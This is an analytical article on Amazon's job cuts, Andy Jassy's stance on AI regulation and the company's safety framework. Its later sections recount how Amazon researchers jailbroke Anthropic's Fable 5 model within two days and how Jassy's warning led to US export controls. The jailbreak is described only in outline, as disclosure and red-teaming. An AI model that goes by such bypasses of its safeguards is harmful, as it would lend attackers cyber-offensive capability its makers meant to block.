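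One possible explanation for the cuts is that they freed money for data centres. Jassy denied that the October cuts were really about money, but Galetti had written of shifting resources to the biggest bets, and AI is plainly one of them. Neil Saunders of the research firm GlobalData told Fortune (2025) that Amazon had to protect its profits because it was investing so much in logistics and AI. He saw the cuts as, in some ways, a tipping point from staff towards technology. The Washington Examiner's headline, *Amazon employees face layoffs as company frees up cash for AI spending*, also links the January cuts to AI investment.

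If each job cost Amazon $250,000 a year in salary, shares and benefits, a figure assumed here for illustration, cutting 30,000 jobs would save $7.5 billion a year. That is only 3.4% of the $220 billion Amazon plans to spend on capital projects in 2026, so the layoffs could pay for only a small part of the data centres. But it is about two-thirds of Amazon's 2025 free cash flow of $11 billion, which investors were watching fall. Amazon took a $1.8 billion charge for severance in the third quarter of 2025, and on the same assumption the 14,000 job cuts in October would recover that in about six months.

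On this evidence, layers of management and earlier hiring probably explain most of the two large rounds of job cuts, and pressure on cash was probably a further motive. AI probably directly caused only a small share of the cuts in 2025. It may have caused a larger share of the 2026 cuts to customer service and seller support, but Amazon has published nothing that shows how much.

### Excuse or understatement?

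Some critics think Amazon is using AI as an excuse for ordinary cost cutting. KUOW, a Seattle public radio station, reported that some employees considered the company's rapid embrace of AI "more investor spectacle than substance". The charge has some basis, since Jassy had not named an office team that AI had made leaner, and Amazon had cut nearly as many jobs before.

Jassy's behaviour in October 2025 counts against the idea that he was using AI as a flattering excuse for the job cuts. He did not claim that AI had replaced 14,000 people, even though Mahaney had all but invited him to say that the technology was paying off in lower headcount. Such a claim would have helped him justify Amazon's spending to investors, as the company expected to put about $125 billion into capital projects that year, much of it for AI.

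Gizmodo wrote that Jassy was "quick to downplay" any connection with AI. He had told staff in June to expect a smaller workforce because of AI, but when Amazon cut 14,000 jobs in October, he gave a different reason. He also had a motive to avoid the subject, because many employees had reacted badly to the memo. But there's no need to assume he was hiding anything, since his forecast was for the next few years, and by saying "not right now, at least" he allowed that AI might cause later cuts.

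Much of this dispute comes from two meanings of "AI-driven". In the narrow sense, AI takes over an employee's tasks and the company no longer needs the employee. In the wider sense, managers cut jobs because they expect AI to change their business and want a smaller organisation ready for it. Jassy denied the narrow claim but more or less conceded the wider one when he linked being lean to the technology transformation. If Amazon would have kept some of those 30,000 people without generative AI, then AI caused those job losses, even if no AI system could do the work. Nobody outside the company can say how many people this applies to, but the earlier cuts suggest that Amazon would have let many of the 30,000 go anyway.

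### Why the cuts do not settle the forecast

Jassy predicted a smaller corporate workforce, and its size depends on more than layoffs. Amazon does not regularly publish a count of its office staff, so there is no official figure for how many remain. The usual figure of about 350,000 comes from Reuters in late 2025, and AfroTech repeats it alongside a total of 1.55 million employees.

Amazon's total headcount is a poor measure of its office job cuts because most of its 1.55 million employees work in warehouses and delivery. Cutting 30,000 office jobs lowers the total by 1.9%, and Amazon planned to hire 250,000 seasonal workers for the 2025 holidays.

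The 30,000 cuts would have reduced Amazon's corporate workforce from 350,000 to 320,000 only if everyone affected had left and Amazon had hired nobody. Amazon gave most of those affected 90 days to look for another job inside the company, and those who found one stayed. In October 2025, Galetti described the 14,000 cuts as an "overall reduction" after allowing for hiring in other areas. That is the closest Amazon has come to reporting a net fall, but she was describing a plan, not a later count of employees. In January she wrote only that the cuts would affect about 16,000 roles and that hiring would continue.

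People also quit. If 10% of Amazon's office staff did so each year, another invented figure, the company would have to hire 35,000 people a year to keep its headcount steady, more than it cut in the two large rounds. Speaking about technology companies in general, an economist told OPB that layoffs affect a tiny fraction of the labour market and that the bigger change is that companies are hiring less. Amazon could therefore fulfil Jassy's forecast without another layoff by replacing fewer of the people who leave.

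## Jassy on responsible AI and regulation, and his 2026 warning about Anthropic's models

Jassy has talked far more about AI's benefits to Amazon and its effects on staff than about its dangers or regulation. He doesn't discuss AI regulation in his shareholder letters, and his remarks elsewhere are brief, mostly answers to interviewers' questions. His most consequential act on AI safety was holding two private conversations with US officials in June 2026. Nearly everything publicly known about them comes from unnamed sources.

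### What Jassy has said in public

At a Harvard Business Review summit, Jassy said that the transition to AI might be unusually fast, that developers must build their models responsibly, and that schools might not be preparing people for the change. Hardly anyone who builds AI would dispute the need for responsibility, but people disagree about which tests a model must pass, who runs them and what happens when it fails. Jassy does not seem to have set out a view on those questions.

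He was more specific about chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule, which limited how many advanced AI chips American companies could send to most countries. When an interviewer told Jassy the following month, in Bloomberg's *Alexa+ Will Be Biggest, Best Use of Generative AI* (2025), that Microsoft had just complained about the limits, he said Amazon shared the concern. He objected that the government had brought in the rule quickly and that it restricted natural allies of the United States. He argued that companies in those countries needed chips to use platforms like AWS, and that if America did not supply them it would "give up that business and those relationships" to countries that could.

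That is a fair objection if buyers can get comparable chips elsewhere. But Jassy weighed only the lost business and partnerships and did not mention the rule's purpose, which was to keep the computing power for advanced AI from rivals such as China. AWS also stood to lose sales. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

In an interview with CNBC (2025) the same week, Jassy said he had never understood how governments expected to find the best answer for their economies without working closely with business. He was optimistic about the new Trump administration because it seemed to want to hear what companies had to say. He was talking about economic policy in general, though the remark is probably the nearest he has come to a philosophy of regulation. (He also called safety "priority zero" in that interview, but he meant injuries in Amazon's warehouses.)

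In the CNBC interview, Jassy also discussed the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which AWS had added to Bedrock within a week. He said he did not know how many Western companies would run applications with sensitive data on them. He left that decision to customers, saying that if they were comfortable, "great", and if not, they would use other models. Sixteen months later, he took his concerns about an American model to the Treasury secretary.

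### Amazon's commitments as a company

Amazon made its first formal promises on AI safety in July 2023, when it and six other developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test their models before release. In its post on the commitments, Amazon cited its security testing and its AI Service Cards, which describe the intended uses and limits of AWS AI services. In May 2024, it signed further commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. These cover testing by people who try to make a model misbehave, incentives for outside testing, and openness with governments, but AWSInsider (2024) noted that they are not legally binding.

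The most concrete promise is in Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which the company published in February 2025. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Amazon sets "critical capability thresholds" in three areas:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- automated AI research that could lead to severe harm in the other two areas

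If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon will not deploy it without appropriate safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave feedback on the draft. Amazon has applied the framework to Nova Premier, one of its models, and concluded that the model was safe to release.

Amazon called the framework a living document, but its November 2025 transparency report for the G7's Hiroshima process still linked to the same version. The report also mentioned work with outside experts on updated thresholds. A month later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed Amazon among twelve companies that had published such a policy.

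These commitments are typical of the industry, and Amazon still decides whether its own safeguards are "appropriate". The framework covers risks from models Amazon develops, but much of its AI business is selling and hosting other companies' models, including the Anthropic model Jassy warned about in June 2026.

### From Fable 5's release to its withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting security holes in software that the company held it back from general release. It gave access to a small group of organisations so they could repair their own systems first. Amazon was one of the original 12. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block its use in cyberattacks.

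Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to give answers its safeguards are meant to block. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Jassy brought up the vulnerability on a call with White House officials that had been scheduled for some time to discuss another subject. The officials encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy described the jailbreak to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs.

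White House officials met to assess the claims. Security researchers tested Amazon's findings before the government decided on restrictions, according to iClarified (2026), which cited The Wall Street Journal.

On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the administration called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes and provided no details of the threat, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An administration official told Axios that talks had begun early that morning and gone on for hours. Soon after 5 p.m. the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter placing Fable 5 and its underlying model, Mythos 5, under export controls.

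Export controls are US rules that restrict giving a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic therefore needed permission to serve any foreign national, even its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. The US government had never used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

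Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June. Under the terms reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Users began to regain access on 1 July.

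### Where the accounts conflict

Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied that Jassy made the calls. Its spokespeople gave several outlets the same statement, that for a large cloud provider "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that Amazon does not share the details. They did not say that the government had asked for Amazon's view, though a reader could easily infer it. Jassy does not appear to have commented publicly on the calls since.

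Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that one source familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Nolan could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable at the White House's request or on its own initiative. Four days later, she and Herrera reported that Jassy had raised the matter himself on a call about something else. Both accounts could be partly true, for example if officials asked for Amazon's findings only after he mentioned them. Amazon also had its own reasons to test the model, since it was already working with Mythos and cyberattacks are one of the three dangers in its framework.

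Axios reported calls from Amazon "as well as at least five other companies", or at least six in total. GeekWire, citing Axios, put Amazon "among at least five". Axios's original wording should take priority, and The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* also counts Amazon separately from the other five. None of these reports names the other companies. Jassy was probably not the only chief executive to raise concerns, since a source in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) said he was "among tech leaders" who did.

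The size of the flaw is the central dispute. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said the security holes it turned up were minor ones that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Administration officials believed that it unlocked dangerous abilities. Two outside experts sided more with Anthropic:

- Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. In her view, the researchers had used the model for the kind of work that defenders need AI to do.
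- Andrew Morris, founder of GreyNoise Intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that the report showed Fable finding bugs in at least four programs, but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information", according to GeekWire.

The government may have known more than it made public. Semafor's sources said officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not find out why they suspected this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. The public evidence seems closer to Anthropic's description of the flaw.

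If other models can do what Fable did once its safeguards were bypassed, as Anthropic argued in its defence, then either Fable added little danger or several models on the market are dangerous. Jassy leaned towards the second view, according to Herrera and Nolan. The administration took neither view, and an official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they fell below the level Mythos had set. If Herrera and Nolan's account is accurate, Jassy warned about frontier models in general, but the government acted only against Anthropic.

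### Critics and defenders of the order

Dean Ball, a policy expert who had served briefly in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme hawkishness on security. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought it stood on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed the powers Lutnick used for AI systems that anyone can reach online. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California complained to Reuters that the order even barred Anthropic's British and Canadian employees from research. Jassy had made a similar objection to the Biden chip rule, that it hit allies. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Jassy asked for export controls.

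Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that labs might become less open with the government if they could lose a product by being candid. The same may be true of companies that test each other's models, since the next team to find a jailbreak will know that reporting it to officials could take a product away from millions of people.

David Sacks, a White House adviser who had long accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, defended the administration. He wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Reuters. He denied any link with Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic about the release. The criticism has some merit, because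 Anthropic had itself described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for the public and had little reason to be surprised that officials took a hole in the safeguards seriously, however small.

But according to Herrera and Nolan, officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way, with no known fix. By that standard, no lab could release a model as capable as Fable. Anthropic argued that the standard it was held to would essentially halt all new releases across the industry. The controls ended on much more modest terms, which Anthropic could meet.

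### What Amazon stood to gain or lose

Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with cloud computing and competes with it through the Nova models. It had put about $13 billion into the company by then. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but it could bias Amazon either for or against Anthropic.

Amazon owned a large stake in Anthropic and had good reason to keep quiet, because Anthropic had filed to go public and a government ban on its best models could have damaged the offering. Amazon was also a supplier to Anthropic, and had little to gain from a customer losing its main product. It could have hoped to benefit only as a competitor, and the benefit would have been small, because observers do not usually rank Amazon's Nova models with the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

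Other motives fit better, and any of them could explain Jassy's phone call. AWS runs systems for governments and banks, so a model that helped attackers could harm Amazon and its customers. If criminals had later used the jailbreak and it had emerged that Amazon knew about it, the company would have had a lot to explain. Jassy may also have wanted the goodwill of an administration that regulates Amazon and buys from it, or he may simply have been worried.

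Amazon can be criticized for acting so quickly. Security researchers who find a flaw commonly give the maker weeks, often 90 days, to fix it before they publish. Anthropic had two days at most before Jassy told the government. But telling officials privately is different from publishing, and an unfixed flaw in a model the public can already use is dangerous from the first day.

Jassy very probably did raise concerns with senior officials. The Information, Reuters, The Wall Street Journal and Fortune all reported it from unnamed sources, and Amazon did not deny it, though the outlets may have shared sources, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. The unnamed sources can't establish his motive, because none of them could report what he intended. Two people familiar with Amazon said he made a chance remark on an unrelated call. That account suits Amazon, as does the detail that he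 was worried about every lab. The people who called the flaw trivial were mostly close to Anthropic, and those who called the order a last resort worked for the White House.

Herrera and Nolan could not say whether Jassy expected export controls, but they were almost certain he knew of the tension between Anthropic and the administration. The Washington Post had reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable came out. Jassy's warning therefore probably affected when the order was issued more than whether officials wanted one. One engineer said Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched".

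### The September 2026 statement

Three months later, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a long essay calling for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed him. The chief executives of Nvidia and Meta disagreed, and said companies should assess and control the risks themselves. Amazon said nothing in public until Thursday 17 September, according to 李 (2026) in *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论*.

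Amazon answered through a spokesperson, whom IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026) identifies as Tom Parnell. He said that Amazon did not see "a choice between progress and safety", and that developers should release models only when they are ready and safe to use, after rigorous testing and with strong safeguards. He added that there were risks if this did not happen "collectively", and that he believed the industry would work with government on the right protections. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) noted that Amazon had not called for a slowdown.

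Parnell's position is roughly that every company should do what Amazon had already promised in its framework. By saying "collectively", he conceded that one careful company is not enough if its competitors are careless. But he proposed no way of making them careful and did not say who should decide when a model is safe. A test strict enough to change how companies behave would slow the industry down, whether or not anyone called it a slowdown.

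Amazon has a commercial reason to avoid the word, because it sells computing power to the labs and was spending heavily to expand that business. The reason is weaker than it looks, since customers would keep using existing models during a pause in building new ones, and Jassy had told investors that Amazon already could not meet demand.

Other Amazon executives have supported international coordination more than binding rules. David Zapolsky, its head of public policy, argued in 2024 that the United States and its allies should agree on common safeguards, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Amazon Calls for Global Alignment on Responsible AI Policies*. ARPU's *Amazon's Security Chief Is Wary of AI Safety Rules* reports that Steve Schmidt, its security chief, has favoured a hands-off approach because he fears regulation would slow progress. In November 2026 Garman said that AI safety could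 not rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in using AI, according to Moore (2026), in *Get the foundation right*. Parnell's statement on government was vaguer, promising cooperation on "protections" without backing or opposing any of the AI bills then before Congress.
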